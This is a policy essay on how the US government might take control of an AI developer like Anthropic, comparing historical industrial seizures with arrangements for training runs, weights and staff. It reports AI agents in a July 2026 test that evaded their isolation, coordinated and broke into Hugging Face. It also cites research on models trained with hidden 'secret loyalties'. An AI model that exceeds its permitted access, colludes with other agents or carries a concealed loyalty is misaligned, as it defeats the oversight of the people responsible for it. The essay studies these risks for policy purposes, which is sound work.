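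Advance warning of a seizure would be more dangerous at an AI developer than at a factory, because a few weeks' notice would give people time to copy the model weights. In 1952 the steel companies could see for weeks that Truman might seize their mills, and the mills were still there when Commerce Secretary Sawyer took them over.

Model weights also lose value quickly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts on new models and contract discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters. The Murray Company could make much the same artillery shells in South Boston for almost three years, but an operator who kept Anthropic's current models running and let the research stop would soon be selling an outdated product.

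### A staff that rivals would hire

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has shown how much power such a staff has. In November 2023 its directors used their clear legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. Air Associates' directors also replaced a president in 1941, but no rival had offered jobs to all the workers there.

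The threat worked partly because the employees acted together and wanted one simple thing. After a government takeover, they might disagree about whether to stay, and other developers might not be able to hire them all. But if the government took over only one company, its competitors could still recruit, and they would need to hire only the few people who best understood how to train the next model.

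Money would be a weak way to keep the most senior people. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts each of Anthropic's seven co-founders' holdings at about 240 million shares. Each holding was worth about $21 billion at the closing price on November 20, though all seven have pledged to give away 80 percent. McAdoo could keep railroad executives by paying them $40,000 or $50,000 a year, but no federal salary would make a comparable difference to Anthropic's co-founders.

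Some employees also care a great deal about what the company does with its models. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon announced he had quit Anthropic because it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". A government operator might persuade people like Coxon to stay if it slowed development, but it could lose others if it wanted faster work on weapons.

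### Rented computers and $895 billion in commitments

Anthropic runs its models mostly on computers that belong to other companies. In a filing on November 2, 2026, it disclosed about $895.4 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Computing took 58 percent of its $17 billion third-quarter revenue, or roughly $10 billion, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026).

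The $895.4 billion total of Anthropic's commitments overstates what an operator would have to pay at once. The payments run to 2045, and most of the longer-term ones fall after 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026). About $213.8 billion depends on contractual conditions or comes with termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026), but the remaining $680 billion or so does not. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) puts the amount due in the twelve months after September 30 at $70.7 billion, or about $190 million a day. That year's total is well above the $49.5 billion that the Treasury put into General Motors altogether.

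Anthropic can afford this for now. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and Zinner reports that it expected to keep about $117 billion from the November share sales. Officials therefore could not make it accept a new chief executive by threatening to withhold a loan, as they did at AIG and GM. A government operator would run through the money faster if customers left, and a foreign bank or drug company might not want to send its data to a business run by the United States government.

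An order to seize Anthropic would not by itself cover the data centers it rents. Byron had a similar problem at Montgomery Ward, where the Army took over extra establishments because the seized ones could not operate without them. Anthropic's data centers belong to some of the largest companies in the world, and their contracts govern when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it does not pay the rent. Zinner found no evidence that a supplier had used its rights under these contracts to put pressure on Anthropic.

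Google would be an especially awkward supplier for a government operator because it sells computing to Anthropic, owns 13.4 percent of Anthropic's stock and makes competing models. The operator would depend on Google's cooperation every day, and Google would have a commercial reason to want Anthropic's customers and researchers.

The company is trying to rent less computing capacity at short notice. It blamed its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million mainly on short-term computing, which costs significantly more than capacity under its multiyear contracts. It is also building dedicated infrastructure called Anthropic Direct. An operator would have to decide whether to continue such projects, much as U.S. Steel had to decide in 1952 whether to finish its plant at Morrisville. Stopping them would save money now but leave the company short of computers later.

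### Supervising AI agents

Unlike the managers of a seized mine, who supervised miners, managers at an AI developer supervise both people and large numbers of AI agents, which write code, run experiments and use the company's computers at all hours. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to improve AI, and notes Anthropic's claim that it would lose to rivals if it failed at this. If a government operator switched the agents off until officials understood them, it would give up much of the research.

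Leaving AI agents on has risks too. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but many communicated and joined the attack.

The safeguards in that test failed even though OpenAI's own specialists had set it up. Officials new to the company would know less about what the agents could access and which warning signs mattered. They would also have trouble inspecting the agents' work the way federal inspectors checked coal mines, by visiting and measuring the dust. Hundreds of agents produce far more code and messages than a person can read, so the operator would rely on monitoring software and the employees who built it.

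Inspectors had found the hazards at the Centralia mine, but officials did not act in time. Officials running an AI developer might not get a clear finding to act on. From the first hour of government control, they would at least need someone on duty with the authority and technical ability to stop the AI agents.

### Who controls Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company has five classes of common stock:

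| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and others | 49.9% of the general shareholder vote | Yes |
| F | A company of the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general shareholder vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of a majority of the board | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
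| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, and the general shareholder vote elects the other three. The trust has room for five trustees, who are supposed to have no financial stake in the company. In October 2026 it had four:

- Neil Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, as chair
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
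- Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security

AIG's trustees voted shares for the benefit of the Treasury, and the New York Fed filled any vacancy among them. Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors without the involvement of any government agency.

It is not fully clear how secure the trust is. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) found nothing in the charter in force before the listing that let other shareholders override the trust. The trust agreement is not public, but loops presumes that it lets a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. Mowshowitz concludes from the later filing that the founders could overrule the trust if the employees joined them. If so, Anthropic's employees have a formal role in deciding who controls the company, as well as the power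 to leave it.

OpenAI has a simpler structure. Since October 2025, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation has controlled the public benefit corporation that runs the business. After the reorganization, the foundation held about 26 percent of the company and Microsoft about 27 percent, but only the foundation could appoint directors. It could also remove them. OpenAI negotiated this arrangement at length with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, so state officials already have some influence over its governance, though none over its daily operations.

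### What ordinary shares could change

Suppose the Treasury bought 60.8 percent of Anthropic's Class A stock, the same share it held of General Motors' common stock. It would cast about 30 percent of the general vote, and the founders could outvote it for every seat. Even if it bought every Class A share, it would have only 49.9 percent of that vote. In a passage of its filing that Lichtenberg quotes, the company warns that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of shareholder votes.

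Buying out Amazon and Google would not help the government much. Together they own about 28 percent of the company, and their shares would become Class A if sold to an unaffiliated buyer, but this would only divide the same 49.9 percent of the vote among more holders.

The position would change in two situations. If most of the founders could not agree on a vote, their share would follow the split among Class A holders, so a majority holder of Class A could choose three directors. The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of them have remained in their company for 90 days. After that, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which would slow any new owner. In both situations the trust would still elect a majority of the directors.

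A federal shareholder would share in the company's gains, and under Delaware law it could sue if the directors failed to balance interests as required. It could also vote on charter changes that would harm its own class of shares. But it could not dismiss the chief executive, order a model withheld or decide who had access to the weights.

The government would need the trust's single Class T share or the trustees' cooperation to control Anthropic through stock. Crowley could elect General Aniline's whole board in 1942 because he held about 97 percent of its ordinary voting shares. Anthropic's filing covers the possibility that someone with other aims acquires the Class T share, in which case its directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions. But those provisions are so broad that a determined new board could probably use them to justify very different policies.

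### Federal stakes and calls for nationalization

President Trump said on June 5, 2026, that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters, according to Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders had recently proposed that the public own half of each large AI company. Senior officials had also held preliminary talks with developers about shares or profit-sharing, according to news reports cited in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

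These proposals are mainly about who should share in the profits and include little about who would manage the companies. Half of Anthropic would be worth about $750 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before its listing, but if that half were ordinary stock, the holder could not elect even one director against the founders' wishes.

The administration's recent stakes in other companies gave it limited powers. In August 2025 it agreed to take about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants that Intel had not yet received. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Two weeks earlier Trump had demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign, but Tan kept his job.

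The government got more power at U.S. Steel through a single "golden share", which it received when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company in June 2025. The share lets the president block certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh or production abroad. That September the company dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its mill in Granite City, Illinois, after the administration objected. A veto like this works well against a plant closure, which is visible and which the company must plan in advance, but it doesn't let officials run the mill.

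Ackerman wants to go much further and nationalize the AI companies. He compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that outsiders cannot tell whether the people building it are risking human extinction or exaggerating to raise money. His complaint about secrecy is a good one, but the government could also address it with inspectors and disclosure rules, without owning the companies.

The R Street Institute, which favors free markets, rejects both full government ownership and partial stakes. It argues that officials would decide which firms and technical approaches deserve support, and that taxes and general regulation would deal with the risks better. Such favoritism is a real danger when the government is an owner, a regulator and a large customer at once. But government stakes differ too much to be treated alike. The Treasury, for example, held most of GM's stock and still let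 the board keep Opel over German objections.

Nationalization has become a serious political proposal, and the president has publicly favored partial ownership. Neither is close to an order putting a named official in charge of a developer.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The closest the government has come to a direct fight over control of an AI model was a contract dispute with Anthropic. The company's terms barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses" within three days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). Anthropic refused, and in early March Hegseth declared its products a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon ordered them removed from its systems within 180 days.

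On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that decision 2–1 under a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to keep it from performing national security tasks the Pentagon considered authorized (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. In August a federal judge in California had ruled that the Pentagon acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for its criticism, but that case concerned a designation under a different rule. Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the Washington case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

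The majority accepted that a developer's continuing influence over its model can itself be a security risk. It did not have to find that Anthropic had secretly changed Claude, and the company's refusal in February had been open. The ruling let the government, as a customer, stop using a supplier it did not trust, but gave it no power to take over the company.

In 1942 an Army inspector could measure an artillery shell from S. A. Woods and reject it, but a government operator could not check an AI model that way. Someone who trains a model can change how it responds in rare situations, and ordinary testing may not reveal the change. If officials took over Anthropic because they feared what its staff might do to Claude, they would need people with the same skills to check it, and most of those people would already work for Anthropic or one of its rivals.

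## The past arrangements applied to an AI developer

Suppose Congress passes a law that lets the president take control of one leading AI developer for a year, and the president uses it at midnight on a Sunday. The developer is halfway through a ten-week training run on rented computers. Hospitals, banks and government offices use its previous model, and thousands of AI agents are writing code and running experiments overnight. By Monday morning someone has to decide whether the training run continues, whether the agents keep working, and who can still access the weights.

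We assume that the law covers the rented computers and allows every arrangement the government has used since 1917. For the two arrangements that work through shares, we also assume that the government holds whatever stock elects the board, which in Anthropic's case would not be the ordinary shares.

Pausing the training run would be technically easy. Developers save copies of a partly trained model as they go, so little work would be lost, though the rent on idle computers would continue. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, expects that getting permission would take longer than the pause. Someone could also steal the model's weights from any saved copy.

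The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it clarifies. The table therefore shows who would make particular decisions. Nobody has tried any of these arrangements at an AI developer, so its entries are inferences from the older cases.

| Arrangement | Training and release | Security and access to the weights | If executives refuse | Would key staff stay? | Main conflict of interest |
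|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive kept as operating manager | The chief executive, unless the agency orders otherwise | The company's security team, with government inspectors | The agency can shut them out of the business, but the company still employs them | Most would at first | The chief executive expects to run the company for its owners again |
| Managers made federal officials and cut off from the company | A federal manager, under the head of the agency | The federal manager | They stay with the company, and a deputy takes the federal job | Many would, if they respect the manager and keep their pay | Managers may still own shares or want their old jobs back |
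| Rival developer under contract | The rival runs training; the agency approves releases | The rival's engineers, under the agency's rules | The rival replaces them but still needs their knowledge | Many would leave | The rival learns secrets it can use in its own products |
| Military command | The commanding officer runs training; the Secretary of Defense approves releases | Military security staff | The military can punish those it has commissioned; civilians can quit | Probably the fewest | The military is also a customer |
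| Trustees voting the shares | The company's chief executive and board | The company | The board can dismiss them | Most would | Trustees who must maximize the shares' value may resist costly caution |
| New chief executive chosen by a government shareholder | The new chief executive and board | The new chief executive | The board can dismiss them | It depends heavily on who gets the job | The government is owner, customer and regulator at once |

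### If the managers stay

In 1952 Sawyer told the steel presidents to follow their established practices. The same instruction to a seized AI developer would let the training run continue, because continuing is the established practice. An official who wanted a pause would have to order one, probably on the advice of the chief executive, who would have a reason to want the run finished. The company would then have a new model to sell when the government returned the business. The chief executive might also be right that finishing is safe, but the agency would have trouble finding anyone equally well informed to check.

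If he refused an order, the agency could take away his access to the offices and computers. The board could keep him on full pay, as Montgomery Ward kept Avery, and the staff would know he might be back within a year.

This arrangement would change the least for researchers, so most would probably stay, though they might work less hard. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former technical employee of a leading developer, imagines the government forcing Anthropic to produce a version of Claude without certain refusals. Employees work fewer late nights and write more memos to protect themselves, but nobody goes on strike. The altered model takes twice as long as usual to produce, and three or four crucial people leave within a month. An inspector would find this kind of resistance very hard to prove.

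Under McAdoo's rule, the chief executive and a few deputies would resign from the company and work only for the agency. Anyone who declined could represent the owners in the dispute over compensation, as many railroad officers did, so a refusal need not lead to a fight like the one with Avery. The agency could replace them with someone one level down, such as the head of training.

The managers' shares would be a harder problem. A federal manager who kept company stock could gain millions from a successful release. If the government required a sale, the manager might have to sell just after the takeover had lowered the price. Compensating managers for that loss would be expensive, but the agency would have to compensate only a handful of people.

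### If outsiders take over

Only a rival developer is likely to have a full replacement team. A company able to finish another developer's training run would almost certainly be its competitor, whereas the Murray Company was not an obvious competitor of S. A. Woods. The rival's engineers would see the weights and the training methods, and would still know them when the year was over.

The rival would probably pause the run while its people learned the system. As jhallard points out, a competitor can quickly use another company's computers but may struggle with methods designed for a different kind of model. Many of the developer's own researchers might leave rather than help, as Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over disagreements about safety. A contract with a rival therefore looks like an emergency measure for when the original staff have left and someone has to keep the systems safe.

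An officer could take charge faster than any of the other outsiders and would bring security staff. The Army could also commission the chief executive, as it did with railroad presidents in 1950, and he would then have to obey orders about the training run. But it could not realistically commission everyone he depended on. Some researchers would object to working under the military, and others are foreign citizens who might not get a security clearance.

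The officer's department would also want to use the model. The department might favor a release that helped with planning or cyberattacks over one that hospitals needed, or cut safety tests short during a crisis. This conflict of interest would remain even if the officer had no financial stake in the company.

### If the government works through shares

Trustees might act too late to affect this training run, which has five weeks left. They would first have to elect directors, who would then have to understand the run and agree on what to do about it. AIG's trustees likewise arrived too late to stop the retention awards of March 2009.

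A trust would be better for a longer period of control. Employees would still work for a private company and keep their stock, and no single official could order a model changed. But if the trustees mainly had to get a good price for the shares, as AIG's did, they would find it hard to justify abandoning a profitable model over a danger that nobody could prove. Congress could give them a different duty, such as safe development, but that would be much harder to measure than a share price.

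A government shareholder could move faster by choosing a new chief executive, as the Treasury did at GM, who could pause the training run on the first day. However, the people best qualified for the job mostly work for rivals and own stock in them, so the government would have to choose between someone with a conflict of interest and someone who needed months to learn the job. A new chief executive also does little good if most of the staff will follow the old one, as OpenAI's directors found in 2023.

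### Published plans for a government AI project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast that by 2027 or 2028 the government would have some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he expected the leading developers to merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps through a joint venture with the government and the cloud computing companies. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, accept constant monitoring and have less freedom to leave, though they would not necessarily become government employees. By late 2026 the government had not created such a project.

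Aschenbrenner argued that no chief executive should have sole command of such powerful AI, and suggested that the Senate confirm the key officials. He said little about who would run the project day to day, and admitted that "scarcely any attention" had gone to how to organize it. His model was "Oppenheimer and Groves", the physicist who directed the Los Alamos laboratory and the general in charge of the Manhattan Project.

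That pairing makes some sense, because it gives an officer control of security and a scientist control of research. But Groves and Oppenheimer recruited people to a new wartime project, while a government that seized an AI developer would inherit employees who had chosen to work for a private company, along with the company's customers, landlords and shareholders. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues more generally that nuclear analogies are misguiding AI policy.

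Hastings-Woodhouse explains in much more detail who would decide. Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts with binding authority. The board would vote before a large training run began, after the main stage of training, before staff used the model internally, and whenever the model got access to more systems. Each time, the technical team would have to present evidence that going ahead was safe, and approval would require a supermajority. The board would rule only on technical safety, while other officials would decide how to use the model strategically.

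The plan also lets any member of the technical staff have a run halted quickly through one designated person, who would stay away from the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. A written justification would follow within about an hour, and more senior people would have to approve longer pauses. The president could order a halt through the same person.

A board like this could oversee any of the six arrangements, and its binding vote would improve on the Manhattan Project, where a panel of four physicists could only advise. But the board would not exist when the takeover began. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests appointing it much as the government appoints its nuclear safety boards, whose members the president nominates and the Senate confirms. The training run would probably end before the Senate voted on anyone. A law authorizing a takeover would therefore need to name someone to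 make these decisions in the meantime.

Letting any employee halt the run would also be riskier at a seized company. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that an employee could use this power for sabotage, and employees angry about the takeover would have an extra motive. Requiring senior approval for any halt longer than an hour would limit the damage. A few false alarms seem worth accepting in order to learn of a real problem.

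### Limits on one person's power

Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, is more worried about who would control a successful project. Its *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively concludes that merging Western AGI development into one project would probably be bad on balance, because it would concentrate power. The paper stresses that this conclusion is very uncertain. For instance, merging might reduce reckless competition among Western companies, but it might also push China to speed up.

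Taking over one developer among several would concentrate power much less, as long as the others remained independent. Hiring one of the others to run the seized developer would remove some of that protection.

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 Forethought paper, considers how a few people might use AI to take over a country. One method is to train a model with a "secret loyalty", so that it appears normal but serves one person's interests. The paper considers senior executives the most serious threat, because they may have access to the weights or be able to demand it. An official who replaced those executives would have the same access.

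They recommend partnerships with companies rather than full nationalization, and oversight by legislators and courts as well as the executive branch. Several companies could sell access to the project's models. Inside the project, different teams would control different stages of development, and the legislature might have to approve the appointment and removal of top officials.

By these standards, control by a single federal manager or commanding officer is the most worrying arrangement, and a majority vote of independent trustees is the least worrying. I think this is a strong reason not to judge the six arrangements only by speed. The fastest ones are fast because one person can give an order without persuading anyone else. A sensible compromise would be to let one official stop a training run but require several people to approve restarting it, releasing a model or copying the weights.

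Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if the first AGI project might end up as something like a world government, it becomes more desirable for governments to lead it under an explicitly temporary arrangement. Like the 60-day deadline in the War Labor Disputes Act, a fixed end date would help stop an emergency power from becoming permanent. But it would also weaken the people in charge because, as McAdoo warned in 1918, employees have less reason to follow bosses they know will soon be replaced.

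### Pay and gradual control

*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes public ownership if investors abandon the two companies. Researchers would be paid in line with the civil service, and those dissatisfied could leave. That would be fair to taxpayers, and during a general collapse of AI companies few researchers might have a better offer. In the hypothetical, though, healthy rivals could hire them right away. AIG Financial Products kept closing out its old contracts after many employees resigned, but that work is easier than designing a new model.

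Other writers expect the government to gain control without any single takeover. In jhallard's scenario, pressure from the Pentagon drives away researchers and then investors, until the developer can no longer pay for its computers. The government guarantees the payments and gets board seats in return. By then the developer has fallen behind its competitors, so the government controls a company that is no longer worth much. This would take longer at a developer as rich as Anthropic was in late 2026.

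The R Street Institute calls equity stakes and profit-sharing "soft" nationalization, and objects that they rest, like full ownership, on the assumption that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. Someone who rejects that assumption can still want a plan for an emergency, because if a president is going to take over a developer, it is better to have decided beforehand who can stop a training run.

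### Three reasons for a takeover

The best arrangement depends mainly on what the government wants. In the first version of the hypothetical, the developer is about to shut down a model that hospitals and agencies rely on, and the government wants to keep it running. Keeping the chief executive is clearly best in this case, because he and his staff know the systems and most of them would want the service to continue. Officials could also tell within minutes if the service stopped, and they could pause the training run to save money without cutting off any customers.

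The coal and steel seizures are good evidence here, because the companies' managers kept their usual jobs and could do what they already wanted. The government would still need to supply money and a legal order to keep the company operating. If the executives had decided on the shutdown for reasons of principle, a willing deputy would be a better choice to run the company.

In the second version, intelligence officials learn that a foreign government is close to stealing the weights. The chief executive could still run the service, but a federal security manager should control access to the weights from the first night. The security manager would need the authority to overrule everyone in the company, and would also need several of its engineers to explain where all the copies are.

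Some of the first steps are fairly clear. The security manager would block large transfers out of the data centers, reduce the number of people with access and require two people to approve every copy. Forethought suggests calculating a digital fingerprint of each finished model and storing it in several places. People could later use the fingerprint to check whether anyone had altered the weights, but not whether anyone had already copied them.

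Aschenbrenner thinks a private company probably cannot withstand a determined foreign intelligence service without government help. He may well be right, and this is the best argument for involving the military or the intelligence agencies. It doesn't follow that an officer should also choose research projects. The Treasury's purge at General Aniline relied heavily on where people were born, which is a warning against giving security staff too much freedom. A similar purge at an AI developer could remove the engineers who know how an intruder would get in.

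In the third version, officials think the developer is building the wrong thing. They want the same researchers to abandon the half-trained model and work on a design that people can understand and control more easily. Keeping the executives would be the worst choice, because they picked the present plan, probably still believe in it, and could expect to resume it in a year.

They would also be very difficult to check. jhallard writes that even when everyone at a leading developer is trying hard, experiments sometimes succeed for no clear reason and training runs sometimes disappoint. An executive who disliked the new design could therefore assign it weaker researchers and fewer computers, then truthfully report that it was going badly, and an inspector could not measure this the way one can measure coal dust.

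The government would do better with a new chief executive who believed in the new design, or a federal manager from inside the company who had argued for it earlier. Either would need enough researchers to agree, since appointing a new president was not enough by itself at Air Associates.

Stopping a project is much easier than starting a different one. An official can end the training run with only control of the computers and someone at the data center to confirm that they are idle. The official could do this in a day under almost any of the arrangements except the trustees. Building a better model requires hundreds of skilled people to try hard, so a president who wants a halt should not assume that the same order will also produce a safer model.

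### Whether factory seizures are a fair comparison

One objection, which jhallard argues well, is that we can learn little about a research company from factories seized over strikes. A steel mill follows a known process, while leading AI developers have no reliable one and change direction constantly. A few researchers hold much of the important knowledge. Many of them are already rich, and California does not enforce agreements that would stop them from joining a competitor. Meta hired top researchers for enormous sums and, by early 2026, had still not caught up with the leading American developers.

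I think the objection is right about output. The recovery of coal production in 1946 is no reason to expect researchers to keep making discoveries under a government manager. Strike seizures are also a poor guide to the third purpose, because officials rarely wanted to change what a seized company made.

The differences between an AI developer and the companies seized in the past are a weak argument against using the older cases at all. Some of those cases had nothing to do with strikes. General Aniline's new directors had to build a research division, and AIG depended on specialists who understood contracts that few other people could handle. The conflicts of interest can also arise at any company, because a manager who expects the owners to take him back has a reason to protect their interests whether the company operates a railroad or trains AI models.

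The differences between these companies and an AI developer often make the lesson stronger. If officials had trouble controlling managers whose work they could inspect, they should expect more trouble with work they barely understand. Outsiders would also need an AI developer's engineers even more than Army officers needed Montgomery Ward's supervisors to run ten stores.

Researchers may not be able to resist a takeover by leaving for much longer. jhallard notes that developers are trying to automate their own research. A developer that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers can resist a government far more easily than one where 15 executives direct AI systems that do most of the work. Officials already know how to put pressure on executives, so a government that waits for this automation might take control without many departures.

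This change had already begun by late 2026. It would make a takeover easier to carry out, but more dangerous if the wrong person were in charge, because researchers would be less able to obstruct any official, good or bad, by quitting in protest. Forethought recommends that employees keep some influence over development even after AI could replace them, partly so that a few people at the top cannot act alone.
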